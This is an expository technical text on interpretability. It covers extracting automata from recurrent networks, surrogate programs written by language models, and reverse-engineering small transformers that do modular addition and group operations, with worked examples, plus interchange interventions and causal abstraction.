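A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and the current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to. When the string ends, its current state determines whether the answer is yes or no. Automata suit *recurrent* networks, which also read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers after each.

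*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which relies on two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a *counterexample*, a string on which they differ.

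L* sorts strings into classes, and each class becomes a state of the automaton. Two strings belong to the same class if they get the same answer whatever ending is added to both. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that a finite automaton can match a set of strings exactly only if the number of classes is finite.

A small example is an imaginary network that outputs whether adding two numbers produces a carry out of the leftmost column. Its input is a string with one letter per column, read from right to left: L if the column's digits total 8 or less, N if they total 9, and H if they total 10 or more. The network's only flaw is that it loses any carry that has to pass through two N columns in a row.

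L* first tests the network on the empty string, L, N and H. The network answers yes only for H, so the automaton needs two states, "no carry" and "carry". L* then tests HL, HN and HH, and the network answers no for HL and yes for the other two. So L leads from "carry" back to "no carry", while N and H keep the automaton in "carry". The resulting automaton is the carrying rule of column addition, so at this point the summary matches the intended algorithm but not the network.

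The equivalence query can reveal the mistake with the string HNN, which stands for sums such as 445 + 555. The automaton gives yes and the network gives no. L* had put H and HN in the same state because both get a yes. But after one more N, H becomes HN, which gets a yes, and HN becomes HNN, which gets a no. They must belong to different classes, so L* splits the state and repeats its membership queries:

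| State | Shortest string | Carry? | Next state after L | After N | After H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | (empty) | no | no carry | no carry | new carry |
| New carry | H | yes | no carry | old carry | new carry |
| Old carry | HN | yes | no carry | no carry | new carry |

This automaton agrees with the network on every string, and L* built it from the network's answers to only 17 strings. L* could not have built it without the counterexample, though. If all digits are equally likely, only 0.45% of three-column sums have the pattern HNN, so a random test of 100 such sums would miss it about 64% of the time.

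Nobody can test a real network on every string, so equivalence queries need an approximation. Weiss and colleagues grouped the network's internal states into a few coarse classes to get a second, rougher automaton, which they compared with the one from L*. Where the two automata disagree, at least one must be wrong, and running the network on a suitable string shows which. The string is then either a counterexample for L* or a reason to divide the classes more finely.

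They compared this with purely random testing on two networks that had learned to recognize balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. With 400 seconds for each extraction, their method produced automata that agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings, while random testing produced automata that agreed on 87.12% and 94.19%. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, and each one that L* proposed was right only up to some depth. The final automata reached depth 8 with their method, but only 2 and 3 with random testing.

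The search also found mistakes by the networks themselves. One had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly but accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses. Another, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues couldn't summarize that network. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. They suspect no small automaton describes what the network had learned.

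Transformers are not recurrent, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) aims to rewrite a transformer as a recurrent network and then approximate it with a *weighted* automaton, which has numbers on its transitions so that it can represent probabilities. The paper also gives a way to test equivalence using only queries, but its formal guarantees cover only a restricted kind of transformer.

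### Programs written by language models

A decision tree or an automaton may be a poor fit for what a network does, and searching through all short programs is slow. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose programs instead.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model investigated models that predict death or dependency in patients. It could only submit data for invented patients and read the predicted risks, and it then wrote code to imitate each model. A run took a median of 16 minutes. Fit was measured by R², which is 1 if the code reproduces all the variation in the predictions and 0 if it does no better than always giving their average. The language model's code scored 0.976 on average, compared with 0.959 for a human analyst's surrogate. Where the audited model was a neural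 network, the scores were 0.941 and 0.925.

Even with an R² of 0.941, the code's predictions of the neural networks' outputs were off by an average of 0.269 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). An error of that size turns a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. A simpler algorithm can also miss what makes the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that matched a network's predictions closely but lost its advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the real data less well than a linear formula fitted directly to those data.

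In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to explain wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed changes to a few lines of a program for the correct rule. The researchers kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. One program, for an answer that many people gave, recoloured the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. That rule fits the first two example pairs but not the third.

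The method found programs for 62.8% of the wrong answers from the language model GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning effort and 54.4% at its highest, and for 51.5% of those from another model, Qwen3.5-27B. These figures don't measure how well the programs predict answers to new inputs, because each program was chosen for reproducing the same answer it is tested on. A program can easily match a single answer by coincidence. For the human answers that the method could explain, it found a median of two different programs each. Every search also starts from the correct program, so the summary is bound to resemble the intended rule to some extent.

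Language models can also write code that imitates one part of a network, if the researcher can see inside it. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the others. They scored each program by how much its weights overlapped with the head's real ones. To calculate the overlap, they took the smaller of the two weights at each position, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger weights. If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%.

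For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best program in the collection was one that the language model had written for a different head. Choosing the best program for each head raised the average overlap from 46% to 61% (elsewhere the paper gives 69%). Hayes and colleagues then replaced the real patterns with programs, and the models they tested still did about as well on multiple-choice questions with 30–40% of the heads replaced. But in GPT-2, removing the same heads had almost the same effect until about half of them were gone, so good scores on those questions are weak evidence for the programs. Next-word prediction was a more sensitive test, and on it, replacing heads with programs did less damage than removing them at every level tested.

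### Choosing the size

More questions in a tree, more states in an automaton or more lines in a program allow a closer match to the network's outputs. At the extreme, the summary is a list of every input with its output, which has perfect fidelity on the listed inputs but explains nothing.

*Description length* combines size and fit by adding the number of bits needed to write down the summary to the number needed to correct its mistakes. For the imaginary carrying network described earlier, a scope of all strings of five columns contains 3⁵ = 243 strings. An automaton with k states needs k bits to mark which states give a yes, and log₂ k bits for each of its 3k transitions. Correcting each mistake requires naming the string, which takes log₂ 243, or about 7.9 bits.

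| Summary | Bits for the summary | Strings it gets wrong | Bits for corrections | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There is never a carry" (one state) | 1 | 108 | 856 | 857 |
| Column addition (two states) | 8 | 13 | 103 | 111 |
| Extracted automaton (three states) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| List of all 243 answers | 243 | 0 | 0 | 243 |

The third state takes nine bits to describe and saves 103. But if the scope is only three columns, the two-state automaton makes just one mistake, HNN, and naming one of 27 strings takes 4.8 bits. "Column addition, except for HNN" needs about 13 bits, fewer than the three-state automaton. The best size for the automaton therefore depends on the scope as well as the network.

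How simple a tree appears also depends on what one counts. On the protein-coding task, the C4.5 tree had 155 questions and TREPAN's had 10, but TREPAN's questions combine several conditions, and its tree contained 36 conditions in all. A third program, whose questions also combined conditions, produced a tree with 66 questions and 455 conditions, which is no easier to read than C4.5's. A short description also isn't always easy to understand, and people may prefer a slightly longer one if it describes a method they already know.

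### Familiar inputs and new ones

High fidelity on familiar inputs may not carry over to new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference using small transformers. Some had learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They were tested on choosing the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. They chose correctly every time on familiar patterns, almost every time on new patterns, and about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

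To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The second layer of these networks did this by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one list for each position to search from and one for each position to search among. Friedman and colleagues simplified the comparison in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most.
- They replaced each list with the nearest of a small set of typical lists.
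- They made the layer draw on only the highest-scoring position, instead of a weighted mixture of positions.

The directions and the typical lists came from 1,000 training sequences. With just four directions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but the two often differed on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. The typical lists gave a similar result. Anyone who studied these simplified networks would have underestimated what the original could do. The version that drew on a single position matched the original on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, so studying it would have led to an overestimate there.

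The simplified lists still recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but they no longer distinguished exact depths clearly. That was apparently enough for the familiar patterns.

Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of gap in larger transformers that had learned to predict the next character in Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time, and the simplified model's predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same program. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so the match doesn't always get worse on new kinds of input. All these networks were still small, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying many parts at once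 might make the gaps larger.

These simplifications changed the network's internal representations, whereas a surrogate imitates only its outputs. The lesson still applies, because the behaviour a surrogate reproduces depends on which inputs were sampled. If no query contains two N columns in a row, the data give no reason to choose the three-state automaton over column addition. A preference for small summaries then selects column addition, which overestimates how well the real network will do, as the single-position network did.

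A larger surrogate doesn't solve this. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) analyses neural networks that approximate a curve by joining straight pieces, and the same arithmetic applies to a surrogate built the same way. Suppose a network's outputs follow x² over a wide range, but someone queries it only between −1 and 4. A surrogate with ten pieces of equal width that meet the curve at their ends stays within 0.0625 of the network everywhere in that range, and one with 100 pieces stays within 0.000625. At x = 10 the network outputs about 100, but extending the surrogate's last piece gives 61 with ten pieces and about 64 with 100.

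### What the outputs leave open

A surrogate and a network can agree on every input and still use different steps, as with doubling first and adding first. The three-state automaton tracks a carry from column to column, but an algorithm that only checks whether the string ends in H or HN gives the same answers. Agreement on outputs also may not show which parts of the input mattered. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, found that two models can make matching predictions while weighting parts of the input differently.

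Untested inputs are a separate problem, which matters in practice whenever the scope is large. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied networks that learned to classify strings of parentheses from ambiguous data. A network could get every familiar example right either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two of each but is not properly nested. If the scope contains only familiar strings, both rules summarize the network with perfect fidelity, and more queries from that scope won't help to choose between them. The study found that networks with certain attention heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so a network's internals can provide evidence that its outputs on familiar inputs do not.

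## Reading an algorithm off weights and activations

Anyone who has a network's weights can look for its steps directly, instead of guessing them from its answers. Researchers call this *reverse engineering*, or *mechanistic interpretability*. It usually goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour, and the inputs on which to study it.
2. Find the parts of the network that the behaviour depends on. One way is to *ablate* a part, for example by setting its activations to zero, and see whether the outputs change.
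3. Guess what each of these parts represents from how its activations vary with the input.
4. Assemble the guesses into an algorithm that leads from the input to the output.
5. Use the algorithm to predict something about the network that nobody has looked at yet, and check the prediction.

The last step matters because a patient researcher can usually find some formula that fits activations they have already seen.

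Small networks that add modulo a prime show the whole procedure. In addition modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 makes 9, which wraps round to 2. These networks have so few possible inputs that researchers can run them on every one. Several research groups have analysed them and disagreed, so they also show what happens to a summary when other researchers check it.

### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

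In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. For each pair, the network computes a *logit*, or raw score, for each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

The network begins by looking up a list of 128 numbers, called an *embedding*, for each input. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites any series of values as a sum of waves, to examine how the embeddings change as the input goes from 0 to 112. The embeddings needed waves of only six frequencies, whereas an arbitrary lookup table would need all 56. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Waves at these *key frequencies* complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over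 the range of inputs.

Such waves suggest positions on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113 and put each number a at the angle wa, so that its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The wrapping round needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number turns its point through k full circles and brings it back to where it was. Nanda and colleagues' summary of the network is:

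1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each key frequency.
2. Multiply these to get the angle of the sum:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores from all the key frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

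A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that requires k(a + b − c) to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller, a + b − c must be a multiple of 113, so c is the right answer.

With modulus 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1, the angle w is about 51.4°. The lookup gives cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(6w) = 0.623 and sin(6w) = −0.782. Step 2 gives:

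- cos(9w) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
- sin(9w) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

These are the coordinates of the number 2, at 102.9°. The scores in step 3, with a second frequency added for comparison, are:

| Possible answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
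| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but adding a second increases the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter far more with modulus 113, where a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015. If the five key frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

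### The evidence for the trigonometric algorithm

If the summary is right, each part of the network should contain particular waves, and Nanda and colleagues checked for them. The weights that convert the 512 neurons of the middle layer into logits should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Fitting those patterns left a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the original weights. Each pattern draws on its own weighted combination of neurons, which should vary as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These functions accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation in the ten combinations. A weighted sum of the five cos(w(a + b − c)) terms explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

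They then changed the network and measured its loss, which here depends on how much probability it gives the right answer:

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons by fitted formulas with one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 0.00000012 |
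| Remove the ten combinations of neurons | 5.27 |

Without the ten combinations, the network does worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the other frequencies at once improved the network's performance, so they slightly interfere with the task, though they are still part of what the network computes.

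These losses also show that the summary matches the network on every test question. A wrong answer means that the right one had a probability of at most one half, which gives a loss of at least 0.69 on that question. The network's total loss over the roughly 8,900 test questions is about 0.002, so it gets them all right. The five-term formula for the logits has an even lower loss, so it also gets them all right and always agrees with the network. But the summary "it adds modulo 113" agrees just as often. The evidence that the network uses this algorithm rather than another correct method therefore comes entirely from inside it.

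### Predicting the course of training

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished network and then used it to study training. The network soon got all its training questions right, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the questions left out of training right. This delayed improvement, called *grokking*, makes it look as if the network suddenly learns to add.

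The researchers used the algorithm to define two new measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed. With these measures, they found that the network learned the algorithm gradually, before its test answers improved. The network memorized answers for about 1,400 passes, then built up the trigonometric algorithm until about pass 9,400, with hardly any visible change in its test results. It discarded the memorized answers only after that, and its test loss fell sharply.

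At pass 5,000, partway through training, the summary "it has memorized the training answers" would therefore predict the network's outputs well but omit the algorithm that was about to take over. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* argues that training can build two algorithms at once, and that researchers might mistake the weaker one for noise. It speculates that a harmful algorithm could grow unnoticed in this way. One commenter objected that a mixture of two algorithms is just a different algorithm, and that the network passes through dozens of these during training. On either view, a summary of the half-trained network needs to mention both methods if it is meant to predict what further training will do. The post's claim that the second algorithm starts forming almost immediately is a little too strong, since Nanda and colleagues found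 that the network did not use the key frequencies during the memorization phase.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the *clock* because people add hours in the same way. The clock has to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with every attention weight fixed at the same value, and it still learned to add modulo 59.

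They found that this network uses another method, the *pizza*. It places a and b on the same kind of circle but takes the midpoint between them, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the angle of the sum, or in exactly the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines cut the disc into slices. To find the right slice, the network takes absolute values, which remove the unwanted sign. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, subtracting one absolute value from another also doubles the angle. The final score for an answer c is

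|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Neurons that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute the absolute value |x|. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and the two outputs are added.

The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by a number that depends on how far apart a and b are, so the pizza is weak on some sums where the clock is not. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, that number is 0.22 when k = 1, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08. When k = 2, the number is 0.90, so the second frequency compensates for the first on this sum.

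Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. They removed all but one circle from the embeddings of the network with fixed attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the score of the right answer varied among pairs with the same a − b, on a scale where 0 means that a − b completely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

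The clock is a false summary of the network with fixed attention. It gives the right answers and has the right kind of embedding, but the network does not add the angles as the clock does, and the network's scores depend on a − b, while the clock's do not. This result rules out the claim that every transformer trained on modular addition uses the clock, but it is not evidence against the clock as a summary of Nanda and colleagues' own network, which had ordinary attention.

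Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks may use both, with pizza for some circles and clock for others.

Many of the trained networks fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues found that 34% of the one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless lists circular embeddings as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues among others. That regularity may hold for the networks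 people choose to analyse, but it's risky to assume that a new network has circular embeddings.

### The dispute over shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another group consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of their combination:

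1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the matrix that changes nothing.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total in step 3 is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)). Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is therefore a special case of the revised one, and the old summary still holds.

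Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network trained to combine shuffles of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. Removing the other 15% did not change the loss.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated this set-up and came to a different conclusion. According to the paper, the networks sort shuffles into *cosets*, classes of shuffles that share some property. For example, one coset contains every shuffle that moves the first object to third place. If one shuffle moves the first object to fourth place, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to second, the combination moves the first object to second place. A network can compute this from the cosets of the two shuffles without multiplying any matrices.

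The fit to the logits cannot distinguish between these accounts. For one of Chughtai and colleagues' two representations, the total in step 3 equals the number of objects that c puts in the right place, minus one. For the other, it is 1 if c and the right answer both take an odd number of swaps or both take an even number, and −1 otherwise. Both totals can be described in terms of either matrices or cosets, and the dispute is about how the network computes them.

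Researchers also disagree about whether the later work refuted the earlier summary. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, say that Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that networks learn the matrix algorithm for every group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) treats both accounts as incomplete and offers a more detailed one that combines them. Its proofs about the networks' performance (a later section covers such proofs) support the combined account for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the rest do not fit it. The earlier description of the outputs still seems to hold, but the claim about matrix multiplication was at least too broad.

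### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues instead looked for a coarser description that would cover both the clock and the pizza. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both cosets.

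A prime modulus has no factors besides 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replaced exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the table for 3 + 6 modulo 7, the positive scores belong to 1, 2 and 3 when k = 1, and to 2, 5 and 6 when k = 2. Only 2, the correct answer, is in both groups. This description doesn't depend on how the network computes the scores, so it is true whether the network adds angles or takes midpoints.

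The coarser description can still be used to predict how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough at modulus 113 for a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other answer by more than 0.1 per frequency. Each tenfold increase in the modulus adds about two frequencies. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

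The pizza formula implies that a network will be less confident when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. The original clock account did not include this prediction, and it cannot be derived from the coarse description. Someone who wants to know which sums might fail under noise needs the more detailed summary.

McCracken and colleagues also found networks that use far more frequencies, about half as many as the modulus. These networks had a single middle layer and no learned embedding. The researchers don't know why this happens, and say the networks might be learning something that everyone has missed.

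*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same two lead authors, makes the stronger claim that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. It examines the totals that reach the middle-layer neurons before those neurons replace negative values with zero. If attention had already added the angles, as in the clock, the totals for all pairs (a, b) should form a circle. They would fill a disc if attention had computed midpoints instead.

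They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock algorithm and found a disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found that the two types of attention produced almost the same distribution of neurons. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise from ordinary training.

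If the later paper is right, Nanda and colleagues' second step misdescribes how the network multiplies. Much of the rest would still hold, including the circular embeddings, the key frequencies and the final scores. The two papers' measurements are compatible. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs, and the later paper fitted simple waves to the neurons' inputs. Zeroing the negative values can turn simple waves into products of waves, as taking absolute values does in the pizza algorithm.

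But the case for a single algorithm is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Zhong and colleagues found large differences in how the two networks' scores depend on a − b, which a shared disc at the first layer doesn't explain. McCracken and colleagues themselves report that in deeper transformers, some neurons after the first layer carry waves in a + b, as the clock requires. Whether two such networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is.

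Sometimes an algorithm looks complicated only because the researcher describes it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found waves of every frequency, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to those studies' use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

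The trick is to turn multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7:

| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁴, which is 4. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 18 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The powers of 3 repeat every six exponents, so the network can add the exponents on a circle. The network did use all frequencies when described in terms of the original numbers rather than their exponents, but it was wrong to conclude that it needed a fundamentally different algorithm.

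### How much of a language model these methods recover

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse a single network with about 227,000 weights (calculated from the dimensions they give). They had also chosen a task with a known mathematical structure, which told them what to look for. Researchers have found similarly neat mechanisms in larger models. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, reuses a mechanism for base-10 addition to work out which month comes six months after August. This mechanism leaves nearly everything else the model does unexplained.

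The parts of a language model aren't obvious. A neuron or an attention head often takes part in several unrelated computations, and one computation can be spread over several heads. One common solution is a *transcoder*, a set of simple functions fitted to imitate how activations change from one layer to another. Researchers can then trace which of these functions influence one another on the way to an output. A transcoder is a surrogate for part of the network, and it shares some weaknesses with the surrogates in the previous section. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that its functions differ in form from the network's own weights. This makes it hard to predict what will happen if someone edits the weights or gives the model a different kind of input.

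Their alternative, *parameter decomposition*, splits the weights themselves. It writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and produces one pattern in the outgoing ones. A training procedure adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights, while as few as possible matter for any one input.

The pieces that don't matter for an input should be safe to remove in any combination. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one could ruin the output. Random removals may miss such cases, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations that do the most damage and train the decomposition to withstand them.

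They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and four layers, about 300 times the size of Nanda and colleagues' transformer but less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the pieces had recognizable roles. For example, two of them together detect the word "it" with a linking verb such as "is". The researchers traced how the pieces interact when the model closes a bracket or chooses between "his" and "her". They also hand-edited some of the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

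The simple pieces don't reproduce the original weights exactly, so each table of weights has an extra component that holds the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the decomposed model behaves similarly to the original, and that it achieves a better balance between using few pieces and reproducing the original model than transcoders do.

Even a decomposition that reproduced the model perfectly would be closer to a parts list than a proxy algorithm, because a person would still have to work out what the parts do together. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in detail for only a few behaviours. They hope explanations of single inputs will eventually add up to an account of the whole model, and designed the removal test partly for that purpose.

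## Testing a summary by intervening on the network

Finding the carry in a network's activations shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the carry inside the network and see whether the answer changes as the summary predicts.

### Present but unused

Researchers often look for a variable with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to calculate the variable from the activations. Suppose a probe gives the correct units-column carry for every two-digit sum. If the layer being probed still holds both units digits, the probe may be working out the carry by adding them itself. Even a node that holds only the carry has no effect on the network's answers if all the weights leading out of it are zero.

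In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that probes in general measure what information is present, not how the system transforms it. Ablation has the opposite weakness. If setting a node to zero ruins the answers, the node matters, but not necessarily because it holds a carry.

### Swapping the carry

An *interchange intervention* tests both claims at once. It replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another, and then lets the network run on. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and someone claims that it uses column addition and that a particular node holds the carry from the units:

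1. Run the network on a *base* input, 12 + 34. It answers 46.
2. Run it on a *source* input, 17 + 25, and record the node's activation. The units digits total 12, so the carry is 1.
3. Run it on 12 + 34 again, but replace the node's activation with the recorded one.
4. Make the same change to the algorithm. The units digit is still 6, but the tens digit is now 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the algorithm predicts 56.
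5. Check whether the network also outputs 56.

This is not the right answer to either sum, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. Other outputs give clues about what is wrong with the claim:

| Output after the swap | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 56 | The node holds the carry, and the network uses it |
| 46 | The node doesn't hold the carry, or the network doesn't use it |
| 52 | The node holds the units digit of the answer as well as the carry |
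| 42 | The node holds everything that determines the answer |

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this with two translations. The *alignment map*, τ, converts the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, converts a change i to the network into the corresponding change ω(i) to the algorithm. If "Run" means all the values that result from running something, the condition is

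τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(i))

for every change i that has a translation. The commuting diagram in the first section required a simplified computation to keep pace with the full one. Causal abstraction requires this even after someone has interfered with both.

Some changes to a network don't correspond to any change in the algorithm. For example, nothing in column addition corresponds to setting the network's carry node to −1,000. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because they set the node to a value it takes on a real input, and the algorithm specifies the matching variable's value on that input.

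Geiger and colleagues give a small network for which the condition holds exactly. Its four inputs are each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, and outputs "yes" if both checks have the same result. In the network, two nodes compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both nodes are 0 when the first two inputs match, and one is 1 when those inputs differ. The alignment map therefore assigns the value "match" when the two nodes are equal. Another two nodes do the same for the last two inputs. The nodes in the next layer have no counterpart in the algorithm.

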